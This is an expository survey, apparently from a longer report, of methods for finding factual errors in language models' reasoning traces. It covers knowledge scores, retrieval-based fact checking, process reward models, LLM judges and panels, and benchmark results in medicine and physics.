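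The annotators often disagreed about the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. Jacovi and colleagues moved 18% of the answers they collected to a separate set because each had at least one step where fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label.

### The Knowledge Index and Information Gain

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) turns the lookup procedure into a score. GPT-4o splits a trace into steps, writes a question about the medical fact in each step, retrieves an answer from medical textbooks, and decides whether the step is consistent with it. The *Knowledge Index* is the share of consistent steps:

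KI = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ) / t

Here *t* is the number of steps, and cᵢ is 1 if step *i* matches the source and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-4o is told not to write a question for a step that only restates the symptoms. The formula still divides by all the steps, so the score depends on how the program counts the ones without questions.

The other score, *Information Gain*, measures how much each step helps a reader to predict the right answer. The researchers gave a language model the question and the first *i* steps, and calculated the probability Pᵢ that it would write the correct answer next. They converted this to *perplexity*, which in its standard form is

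PPLᵢ = Pᵢ^(−1/N)

where *N* is the number of pieces of text in the answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the model is certain of the answer, and higher values mean that it finds the answer less likely. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

ΔI = [(PPL₀ − PPL₁) + (PPL₁ − PPL₂) + … + (PPLₜ₋₁ − PPLₜ)] / t

If perplexity falls from 5 to 3 and then to 2, the two steps have gains of 2 and 1, and the average gain is 1.5.

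A step can have a positive gain even if the fact it states is false. For instance, a step that names the right drug but misdescribes how it works would still make the right answer more likely. A true statement can also contribute nothing if it is irrelevant or repeats an earlier one.

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on medical questions: Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code. They used worked examples, in some cases followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows averages over five medical benchmarks: MedMCQA, MedQA, PubMedQA, MedXpertQA and the medical part of MMLU-Pro.

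| Model and training | Accuracy | Knowledge Index | Information Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, worked examples | 52.79% | 63.40% | 2.347 |
| Qwen, worked examples and reinforcement learning | 60.02% | 64.23% | 2.348 |
| R1 version, worked examples | 38.07% | 56.49% | 2.249 |
| R1 version, worked examples and reinforcement learning | 31.48% | 54.29% | 2.309 |

Accuracy rises with the Knowledge Index, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.998 between their averages. The four rows produce that correlation only if the best model's average accuracy is 54.06%, a figure that appears in one place in the paper's text. That model's five scores average 60.02%, which lowers the correlation to 0.987. This is still very high, but four versions of two related models are too few to show that better knowledge caused the better answers.

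Reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen's Knowledge Index from 49.71% to 60.24%, although the training data contained only questions and answers. The researchers think it trained the model to avoid reasoning that contains false facts. In one case, a patient had lost hearing after chemotherapy. The model trained only on worked examples named carboplatin as the cause and wrongly stated that it works by generating free radicals. After reinforcement learning, the model correctly chose cisplatin.

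Worked examples raised the Knowledge Index further, to 63.40%, but Information Gain fell from 0.39 to 0.22. (The 0.22 matches the average of only three of the five benchmarks, which explains why it is so much lower than the values in the table.) The researchers interpret the fall as a loss of reasoning quality. The formula allows a milder reading. All the intermediate perplexities cancel, which leaves

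ΔI = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / t

The score would fall by about the same amount if a trace made the same progress in 1.8 times as many steps, so the lower score may mean only that the model had become wordier.

Information Gain also doesn't measure reliance. The researchers calculated perplexity with an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B to avoid the bias of a model evaluating itself, so the score measures how useful a step is to that copy, and the model that wrote the step may not have used it. The score is also based on the right answer, but a false step often leads to a wrong one. A model that uses 7/5 to reach 227 K depends completely on that step, but the step would probably make the correct answer, 189 K, less likely, giving it a negative gain.

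### How many steps are true

The often-repeated figure that about 90% of models' medical reasoning steps are true comes from *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The study tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on 1,453 patient cases from published reports. GPT-4o discarded steps that were repetitive or added nothing. For each remaining step, it wrote search terms, summarized the top three web pages and decided whether the step agreed with them.

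*Factuality* is the share of the remaining steps that passed. *Completeness* is the share of the reasoning in the original case report that also appeared in the model's reasoning. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis after one round of requested tests | 83–89% | 51–67% |
| Diagnosis with all test results | 84–98% | 75–83% |
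| Treatment planning | 94–97% | 68–78% |

"About 90%" is a rough summary of results that vary with the model and the task. The models stated facts less reliably when they had to reason without all the test results.

The completeness scores probably overstate how much the models overlooked. To treat all five models alike, Qiu and colleagues scored a step-by-step explanation that each gave on request. For DeepSeek-R1, they also scored the longer thinking text it writes before answering. With all test results available, completeness was 78% in the explanation and 91% in the thinking text, while factuality was about the same in both.

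People agreed with 99 of the 100 GPT-4o factuality judgments they checked. But a checker that called every step true would also do well on this test, because most of the steps are true. To show that the method finds false steps, the researchers would need to report what share of the false steps it caught.

Other studies give very different figures. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues had GPT label the steps of a small Qwen model, and graduate students checked many of the labels against references. By this count, 36.4% of the steps were false on a set of medical exam questions and 22.1% were false on 717 biology questions. In the survey *Reasoning4Sciences*, Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026) cite a diagnostic model that was 95% accurate although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. The studies differ in their models, questions and sources, so none of these numbers is a general error rate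 for medical reasoning.

The scoring rules differ too. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), the judge can label a step "uncertain", and the error rate excludes those steps. If 80 steps are correct, 10 are wrong and 10 are uncertain, the rate is 10/90, or 11%, but the true rate could be from 10% to 20%. The judge also ignores hedging, so "the ratio may be 7/5" counts as an error even if the model later rejects it.

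### The two gas problems

Suppose the trace for the piston problem contains "Helium has a heat-capacity ratio of 7/5." The query is "What is the heat-capacity ratio of helium?" A reference table gives about 1.67, so the checker reports a contradiction. The table also supplies the corrected value for a repair test.

Small changes in wording make the error harder to find. If the model writes "the ratio is 7/5" and the extracted claim doesn't mention the gas, the checker may find the entry for nitrogen and accept the value. If the model writes only 300 × 2^(−2/5), it never states the false ratio, and the checker has to work it out from the exponent.

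The trace for the gas that rushes into a vacuum might read:

- No heat enters or leaves the gas, so the expansion is adiabatic.
- A monatomic ideal gas has a heat-capacity ratio of 5/3.
- In an adiabatic expansion, T × V^(γ−1) is constant.
- The final temperature is 300 × 2^(−2/3), or 189 K.

A textbook supports the first two sentences and contains the formula in the third, and the arithmetic in the last is right. The textbook limits the formula to reversible expansions, and a careful judge might flag this. But a judge given only the third sentence has no information that this expansion is irreversible, so it has little reason to object. A separate check of the logic could also pass, because 189 K follows from the first three sentences.

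The checker is more likely to catch the error if the claim includes the situation, such as "When a monatomic ideal gas expands into a vacuum, T × V^(2/3) is constant." A search for that claim should find a passage saying that the temperature doesn't change. But the checker must decide which details of the problem matter, and someone who knows that the vacuum matters has already nearly found the error.

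*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* includes a similar case from medicine. A model recommended fluorometholone, a steroid used in eye drops, without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects and was the better choice. Every medical fact in the model's reasoning was correct, so a check of those facts would give it a perfect score despite the wrong answer.

### Errors in retrieval and judging

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, measured how many errors the procedure finds in 540 answers to questions about mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians had already marked the false statements in these answers. The answers are long-form text rather than reasoning traces, but a checker has to extract, look up and judge claims the same way in both. For each claim, the program retrieved ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million, drawn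 from research abstracts, textbooks and a medical reference work. A language model then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, no evidence, or ambiguous (the passages conflict).

The table shows results for GPT-5.4 with the best search program, on a subset that five clinicians had double-checked.

| Verdicts counted as errors | Marked errors found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 25.6% | 56.4% |
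| Refuted or no evidence | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 55.8% | 47.1% |

Even the broadest rule missed over 40% of the errors. The subset also contains an unusually large share of false statements. Across all 540 answers, the published scores imply that only about 6% of the "refuted" verdicts matched an error a clinician had marked, although the clinicians may have missed some errors.

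The same system found 81.4% of the false claims in SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote to match individual biomedical research papers. Most of the relevant papers were in the collection. A claim about the heat-capacity ratio of helium is more like a SciFact claim, since a standard table lists the value. Many of the claims a model makes in a medical trace have no such entry to check against.

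Retrieval seems to cause most of the difficulty. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search program were suitable in every respect, such as covering the right patients and clearly supporting or contradicting the claim. A claim might give an adult dose of ibuprofen as 400 mg while the passage gives a dose per kilogram of body weight, so the judge has to assume a weight to compare them. Searching the web instead lowered the share of errors found to between 15% and 17%.

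A source can also be too general. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a knowledge graph, a network of medical terms and the relations between them, to write reasoning for training. Its program matched "bilateral optic disc swelling" to the broader entry "Abnormality of the optic disc". A checker that did the same could accept a claim that is true of some abnormalities but false of swelling.

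Judges also made mistakes. Mistral Small 3 found 34.9% of the errors, the most of the six models tested, but its reasoning about the passages was sound only 64% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4. Huang and colleagues attribute Mistral's higher score mostly to luck. GPT-5.4 found no more errors when it was made to reason longer, using eight times as much text.

*MedSNIP* (2026), a system for checking medical statements, addresses some of these problems by instructing the model to search whenever a claim contains a specific number, such as a dose, even if it is already confident of the answer. The model must also look for evidence that the claim is wrong. Looking for contrary evidence matters for the gas too, because a search for "heat-capacity ratio 7/5" mostly finds gases that have that ratio.

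### Looking up only the doubtful steps

Looking up every step takes time and can distract a model with irrelevant passages. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues built PULSE, which uses a probe to predict from the model's activations whether the step it has just written contains a factual error. If the probe predicts an error, PULSE retrieves passages and has the model rewrite the step. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,511 clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*.

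| Steps looked up | Accuracy | Lookups per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 0 |
| Every step | 53.9% | 4.38 |
| Random steps | 55.3% | 2.81 |
| Steps that PULSE suspected | 58.8% | 3.00 |

Choosing the right steps helped, but these results also depended on an unusually good source. GPT-5.1 wrote the passages for this test after seeing the questions, the correct answers and the models' reasoning. The researchers removed statements that revealed an answer, but the remaining text was likely to cover exactly the facts the model lacked.

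Public sources helped much less. Lookups in a collection of medical textbooks lowered accuracy on 500 of the *JAMA* cases from 51.4% to 47.6% with PULSE, and to 45.4% with a lookup at every step. With StatPearls, a medical reference work, PULSE raised accuracy on 600 exam questions from 61.7% to 63.5%, a gain of 11 questions. A checker that finds no suitable passage should therefore report this and leave the step unchanged.

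### Conflicting and outdated sources

The "ambiguous" verdict shows that sources disagree, which a checker limited to "true" or "false" cannot do. A person can then decide whether one source is wrong, the sources describe different patients or conditions, or the question is still open.

The human fact-checkers in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) had guidance on which websites to trust. The criteria are whether a government agency, medical school, large hospital or professional body runs the site, and whether a medical or scientific professional wrote the page. This is a sensible way to choose between sources, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Huang and colleagues found false medical statements even on a university hospital's website.

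The recorded knowledge used for checking may also be out of date. Wu and colleagues describe a trace in which GPT-4o concluded that early steroid treatment is not very effective for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. They count this as a factual error because it contradicts findings published in 2024. Earlier trials of steroids for this condition had mixed results, so a checker using an older textbook might well have accepted the statement.

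Huang and colleagues couldn't measure how often this happens because the passages in their collection have no dates. A checker of medical claims should record the date of each source and prefer current guidelines for questions about treatment. An old table is good enough for checking a value that doesn't change, such as the heat capacity of helium.

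## Having a trained scorer or a language model judge each step

A language model that learned enough about gases in training may recognize, without looking it up, that 7/5 is the wrong heat capacity ratio for helium. Process reward models, which developers train to score steps, and general language models prompted to find the first mistake both depend on such knowledge. They read only the text, so they can judge whether a step is false but can't test whether the answer depends on it.

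### How a scorer learns

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small output layer that gives a score between 0 and 1 at the end of each step, then train the model to match the labels on a large set of example steps.

Those labels can come from people, like the 800,000 that Lightman and colleagues used. Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by sampling instead. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model continues *N* times from the step:

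label = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / *N*

The repair test uses the same count, so in its invented example the false ratio would get a label of 0.05 and the corrected ratio would get 0.85.

Such a label measures how promising a step is, which doesn't always match whether it is true. If the model usually corrects the ratio silently, most continuations from 7/5 will reach 189 K, and the false step will get a high label. A true step can get a low label if the model can't finish the problem. A scorer trained on such labels may therefore learn to pass false steps that the model doesn't rely on.

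### From scores to a verdict

The checker reports the first step whose score is below a threshold as the first error, and passes the trace if there is no such step. Suppose four steps score 0.96, 0.93, 0.41 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker reports step 3. With a threshold of 0.3, it reports step 4, which may only have inherited an error from step 3. With a threshold of 0.1, it passes the whole trace.

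Some scorers need no threshold because they write "correct" or "incorrect" for each step. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a version that writes a reason before each verdict.

The other method uses a general language model with no special training. The model reads the problem and the numbered steps, then gives the number of the first step it judges false, or −1 if it finds none.

### Measuring both kinds of checker

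A useful checker has to find errors without rejecting sound work. The F1 score used here combines a checker's accuracy on flawed traces, *a*, with its accuracy on sound ones, *b*:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on flawed traces and its accuracy on sound ones, which stays close to the lower of the two. A checker that is right on 40% of flawed traces and 90% of sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.40 × 0.90 / 1.30, or 0.55, while the ordinary average is 0.65. A checker that passes everything has an F1 of zero because it is right on none of the flawed traces.

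The checker gets a flawed trace right only if it names the first false step. This rule is stricter than balanced accuracy, which counts a flag at any step of a flawed trace as correct. The stricter rule suits the repair test because an experimenter who edits the wrong step may replace a true claim.

### The LSR-Ben benchmark

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this score in *LSR-Ben* to test 13 process reward models and 11 general models on 3,595 traces. Fifteen language models wrote the traces, which cover four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. The science questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions.

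Three people judged each trace, and those judging science traces had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. They marked the first false step, classified the error and explained what was wrong. If they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could revise their judgments over two rounds. All three agreed on 79.9% of the flawed physics traces and 69.6% of the flawed biology traces in the final set.

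The researchers discarded about 15% of the traces, some because no two annotators agreed and others because the answer was wrong but the annotators found no false step. The second group probably included some of the errors that are hardest to find, so errors may be easier to find in the benchmark than in real use.

The annotators sorted errors into five categories. Their "knowledge-based" errors are what this report calls knowledge errors, and their "factual" errors are what it calls premise errors. "Computational" errors are miscalculations, "logical" errors are invalid inferences, and "other" covers the rest. The table shows the share of first errors in each category for each science.

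| Type of first error | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | 19.6% | 13.0% | 43.5% | 27.1% |
| Premise error | 12.3% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 21.1% |
| Computational | 18.4% | 46.5% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Logical | 44.1% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 39.2% |
| Other | 5.6% | 2.2% | 19.9% | 9.5% |

Knowledge errors are the most common type in biology, and nearly half the errors in chemistry are miscalculations. There is no category for misapplied laws. An annotator could call the free-expansion mistake a knowledge error, because it seems to come from missing knowledge of when the formula holds, or a logical error, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the situation described.

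### Results in mathematics and science

The next table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for three process reward models and three general models. The mathematics column comes from ProcessBench, an older benchmark with the same task. The general models answered without extended thinking.

| Checker | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 48.7 | 40.8 | 33.6 | 46.2 |
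| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 34.4 | 36.9 | 24.4 | 28.8 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 31.0 | 22.4 | 44.3 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 67.6 | 55.3 | 61.6 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 52.7 | 43.7 | 47.3 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 27.7 | 28.9 |

The largest scorer beats GPT-5.5 in mathematics but loses to it in all four sciences. Llama, a general model, does worse than the largest scorer in every column, so breadth alone isn't enough.

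Both kinds of judge do worse on flawed traces than on sound ones. In physics, Gemini passed 88.3% of the sound traces but located the first error in 54.7% of the flawed ones. For the largest trained scorer, the figures were 85.4% and 34.1%.

About half the traces in LSR-Ben are flawed, and false alarms cause more trouble where errors are rarer. Suppose Gemini kept the same accuracy on 1,000 physics traces, of which 100 were flawed. It would locate about 55 errors but also flag about 105 of the 900 sound traces. Someone would have to check each flag, for example by looking up the claim.

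### Which errors each kind of checker misses

Sun and colleagues broke down the results on flawed traces by type of error for the four best process reward models and the four best general models. A checker "misses" an error if it accepts the first false step and every step before it. It flags "too early" if it marks a sound step before the first false one as false.

| Type of first error | Scorers: missed | Scorers: too early | General models: missed | General models: too early |
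|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | 67.2% | 14.1% | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| Premise error | 51.2% | 21.7% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Computational | 54.7% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 27.9% |
| Logical | 50.5% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 30.0% |
| Other | 46.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |
| All | 52.7% | 22.7% | 26.6% | 28.6% |

The scorers located about 19% of knowledge errors exactly, and the general models located about 47%. The two kinds of failure account for the rest. General models had the most trouble with miscalculations, which a program can often find by recomputing the arithmetic.

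The general models also differ from each other. GPT-5.5 missed 15.5% of knowledge errors but flagged a step before the error in 34.3% of the traces containing one. Gemini missed more of these errors (32.9%) but flagged too early less often (18.4%).

Sun and colleagues conclude that general models tend to flag errors that aren't there, while scorers tend to miss real ones. The claim about general models holds for flawed traces but not for the sound science traces, where the same four general models passed about 75% on average and the four scorers passed about 69%. The scorers' average is low partly because VersaPRM passed only 24.2% of the sound physics traces.

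That figure may be due to a badly chosen threshold. For each subject, the researchers chose the VersaPRM threshold that worked best on 40 traces, which is a small sample.

### Longer thinking

General models usually judged better when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. GPT-5.5's score rose from 52.7 to 67.2 in physics and from 47.3 to 58.1 in biology. Gemini's scores were already much higher and rose by less than 3 points in each science.

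The four small Qwen3 models gained 8–18 points in physics but only 1–7 in biology. This may be because extra thinking lets a model redo a calculation, but not work out a biological fact it never learned. GPT-5.5's larger gain in biology fits this explanation if it had already learned most of the relevant facts.

### Why training on mathematics leaves false facts undetected

A checker can usually test a step in a mathematics solution against the question and the earlier steps, so a scorer trained on such solutions learns to detect contradictions and bad algebra. A trace that takes helium's heat capacity ratio as 7/5 instead of 5/3 and calculates correctly from there contains neither. The scorer would have to compare 7/5 with the correct value and treat the difference as an error, and little in its training rewards that.

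In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by training a scorer on more subjects. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 solutions to each of 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and biology. A larger Llama model, which could see the right answers, marked the first bad step in each solution. It also counted irrelevant or hard-to-verify steps as bad, so the scorer learned to reject some steps that weren't false.

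The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the "sound" labels and 70% of the "flawed" labels. They estimate that about a quarter of the training examples are mislabeled.

The first test used scorers to choose between answers. A model solved each question 16 times, and each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by the solution's lowest step score. Compared with an unweighted vote, the scorer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM raised accuracy by 4.8 points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 0.3 in biology. VersaPRM did better than the mathematics scorers in all 14 subjects. In law, it raised accuracy by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

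Zeng and colleagues tested whether the variety of subjects mattered by training one scorer on only the mathematics examples and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The mixed sample gave better results, even in mathematics. Starting from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics worked less well than starting from Llama, which they attribute to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge.

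VersaPRM does less well on LSR-Ben, because this benchmark tests whether it can locate errors. In biology, it beat the largest mathematics scorer, 44.3 to 33.6, although it is only a ninth of the size. In physics and chemistry, however, it lost even to mathematics scorers of about its own size. Training on more subjects helped in biology, but VersaPRM still missed 69.6% of knowledge errors, only slightly fewer than the largest scorer's 72.5%. It may also have had an advantage, because its training questions and LSR-Ben's science questions both come from MMLU-Pro and may overlap.

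In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer on scientific traces in which models ran code or searched the web. They labeled a step as bad if its code or search failed, or if too few continuations from it reached the right answer. On their own test set, the scorer reached 0.769 on a different F1 measure, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5 mini. The lead is small, and the test labels were made by the same process as the training data, so this is weak evidence that the scorer recognizes false scientific claims.

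The scorer's speed is a clearer advantage. On steps that used tools to study molecules and proteins, it took 0.76 seconds and was right 76% of the time. An untrained model of the same size was right 51% of the time. Letting that model run the tools raised its accuracy to 86%, but it then took nearly five minutes.

### Panels of judges

Different judges overlook different errors, so a panel may find more than any one member. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had several models separately read a trace and list its errors, with step numbers and explanations. To combine the lists, either one model read the trace and merged them, or the judges debated under a moderator that saw only the debate.

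The main test was Hard2Verify, which contains 200 solutions to difficult competition mathematics problems. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of false steps flagged and the share of sound steps passed. The LSR-Ben scores are harmonic means of different quantities, so the two aren't comparable.

| Judge | Score | Cost for 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 73.7 | $79.13 |
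| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, lists merged | 80.3 | $6.50 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, after debate | 82.3 | $12.35 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 83.9 | not given |

The best single copy of gpt-oss-120b scored about 69, so even combining copies of one model improves the score. A panel adds little when one member is much better than the rest. GPT-5.4 and four other strong models together scored 84.4, barely more than GPT-5.4 alone.

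Majority voting scored 9–26 points below debate because judges seldom flag exactly the same step. Accepting every step that any judge flagged gave most of the panel's benefit and beat debate for two of the six panels. Most of the gain therefore comes from reading the trace several times rather than from the debate that follows.

On DeltaBench, which adds science, coding and general reasoning, the three-copy panel scored 61.5, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 61.8. Neither benchmark result separates false scientific facts from other errors. If a model has learned the wrong ratio for helium, all three copies are likely to accept it, so a panel of different models would be safer for catching knowledge errors. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the judges' explanations were true. A judge can flag the right step for the wrong reason, and someone who used its correction in a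 repair test would then insert a new error.

### How strong the reader has to be

People may want a small, cheap model to check a stronger one. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied when this works, using 84,396 traces from 12 open models. They gave weak models opening parts of correct traces, varying the length, and measured how often they finished the problem. They call the average success rate *transfer utility*. A model that skips steps tends to score low because the weak model has to fill the gaps.

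They then had small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, judge whether complete traces were right or wrong. In mathematics, the small judges raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with high transfer utility. For the judge Phi-3-Mini, the correlation between transfer utility and the share of its flags that were right was 0.90 with inserted errors and 0.87 with natural ones. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of models matched perfectly.)

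On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the correlation with inserted errors was 0.77, but it fell to −0.09 after the researchers controlled for trace length. They attribute this to a "domain competence barrier", meaning that a small judge can recheck algebra written out in the trace but can't derive a scientific fact from it. Spelling out every step therefore helps such a judge check the calculation in the gas problem, but not the ratio. This evidence is tentative because it comes from only 12 models.

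GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, ranked eleventh in transfer utility. More capable models may thus be harder for weak readers to check, even in mathematics, although GPT-OSS-120B was also among the most concise.

A checker's size also affects how well it performs. Among the Qwen3 models in LSR-Ben, increasing the size from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the F1 score from 26.9 to 40.1 in physics and from 35.1 to 41.7 in biology. But even strong judges can miss false principles, as they did with the misstated engineering rules that Gull and colleagues planted.

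### Using a located error

Telling a model where its error is can help it on a second attempt. Wang and colleagues ran a panel on 1,920 solutions to competition mathematics problems, and the model that had written the solutions retried the 877 that the panel flagged. Before the retry, 57.6% of these were right. Accuracy rose to 71.2% when the model was told only which steps were flagged, and to 76.2% when it also received the explanation and severity of each error. With this added information, the model changed 18 of the 505 originally right answers to wrong ones, instead of 27. The flagged steps were the same in both conditions, so the 5-point difference in accuracy is due to the explanation and severity.

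Developers can also use located errors in training, so that the model makes fewer of them later. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, did this with four small models that solve physics problems. After some ordinary training on worked solutions, each model went through this cycle:

1. The model solves a problem in numbered steps.
2. GPT-4o compares the solution with a reference solution and finds the first error.
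3. GPT-4o classifies the error as a misread problem, a misapplied concept or a miscalculation.
4. The model receives feedback suited to that type and revises its solution.
5. GPT-4o checks the revision, and the training strengthens the model's tendency to write it, in proportion to a reward.

If the model misread the problem, the feedback is an instruction to reread the question. If it misapplied a concept, the feedback includes principles and formulas retrieved from a physics formula sheet. If it miscalculated, the feedback includes the result of running the calculation in Python.

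The reward depends on how far the solution gets before it goes wrong:

*r* = *e* / (*n* + 1)

Here *e* is the position of the first false step and *n* is the total number of steps. In a seven-step solution, a first error at step 2 earns 0.25 and one at step 6 earns 0.75. A solution with no error earns 1. The formula penalizes a late conceptual mistake less than an early slip in arithmetic, even if both make the answer wrong.

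The trained models work without GPT-4o. The table shows their average accuracy on five sets of physics questions. The retrieval column shows results for the untrained models when they could consult the formula sheet.

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | With retrieval | After training on located errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.1% | 53.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.5% | 41.1% | 53.9% |
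| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.8% | 51.2% | 64.4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B | 50.5% | 54.3% | 61.5% |

The gains over prompting were 11–21 points, while training on worked solutions alone gave most of the models little or no benefit. However, Jaiswal and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't test the effect of removing parts of the feedback, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from knowing the error's location or type.

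Conceptual errors were the hardest to remove. On PhysicsQA, the only dataset with reported error types, the share of wrong answers with a miscalculation fell sharply for three of the four models. The share with a misapplied concept fell for both Llama models but rose from 38.6% to 66.1% for Qwen and from 50.8% to 56.7% for Phi.

These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, which became fewer. As shares of all the problems, conceptual errors fell from about 34% to 27% for Phi but rose from about 27% to 33% for Qwen. These converted figures are rough because the human graders classified errors only in answers that followed the required format. Jaiswal and colleagues note that retrieval can supply the right principle without ensuring that the model applies it correctly. For instance, a formula sheet alone would not prevent the free-expansion mistake.

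## Right answers reached through wrong physics

A model can state something false about physics and still give the right answer, so anyone who checks only the answer will miss the error. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied such cases using mistakes that models made on their own. They also tested whether knowing the right answer helps a checker find false steps.

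### The questions and the traces

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. The researchers selected 99 multi-step physics questions that had no images and required an exact answer, not a multiple-choice selection. They used 9 of these to develop their labeling method and later dropped 11 others, some because they were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue depended on a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice.

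GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the remaining 79 questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces. Each trace received two labels, one for whether the final answer was right and one for the first false step, if any. The labeling rule is stricter than the definition of a false step above because it also counts false claims that the model later retracts.

The rule labels the earliest false step, even if a later one affected the answer more. For example, if a body is released from a height of 2*R* in step 2 of a trace when the problem says *R*, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the answer, the label is still step 2.

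### How well the labelers agreed

Physicists labeled 174 of the traces. Two language models separately labeled all 237 in a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude replied. Claude then received a label that GPT-5.5 had produced independently and gave a final verdict. GPT-5.5 had also written a third of the traces, so it judged some of its own work. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

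The table shows how often the physicists agreed with the models, and how often pairs of people agreed in a pilot study with six annotators and 18 traces.

| Question | Physicists and models | Pairs of people in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Does the trace contain a false step? | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first false one? | 51.4% | 43.4% |

Both groups agreed far better on whether an error exists than on where it is. The 51.4% covers only traces in which both sides named a step, and random choices would have matched 15.1% of the time. In the pilot, agreement on the step rose to 64.3% when answers one step apart counted as a match. A checker's answer may therefore be reasonable even if it names the step next to the labeled one.

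In the final labels, 130 traces had a right answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer and a false step. Those 24 are about 16% of the 154 right answers. The true share could be higher, because the labelers knew the right answers and may have read the traces that reached them less critically. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24, so these labels are less certain than most.

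### Faulty answer keys

Of the 99 questions, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Yeadon and colleagues kept 79 questions, corrected the answers to 14 of them, and used the corrected versions in their tests.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found many faults when experts, with help from language models, checked all 2,500 questions in the benchmark. The experts left 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the explanation, and the experts couldn't settle the uncertain cases, so the revised and uncertain questions, nearly three quarters of the total, can't all be counted as having wrong answers.

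One faulty physics item concerned an exciton, which is an electron bound to the positively charged gap it leaves behind in a semiconductor. The reference solution confused the binding energy with two other energies and gave a negative value for a constant that must be positive. In the corrected solution, the constant is 0.5 eV, and the binding energy is 2 eV in the lowest state and 0.08 eV in the third. These values fit the standard formula for a two-dimensional material, in which the binding energy of state *n* is the constant divided by (*n* − ½)².

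GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on text questions with a revised problem or answer. Part of this gain may come from the audit method, because the researchers used models' answers to help find and repair the faults.

A key can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 26 answers to open-ended questions that the key marked wrong but human annotators judged factually correct. Model judges given only the key scored these 26 answers 0.29–0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65–0.78. Across 624 answers, judging by the key alone led to 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections, so a match with the key was much more reliable than a mismatch.

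### What a known answer adds

Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models check the physics traces with different prompts. In some prompts, they gave no reference answer. In others, they gave the reference answer as an unverified suggestion, or told the models it was correct but warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

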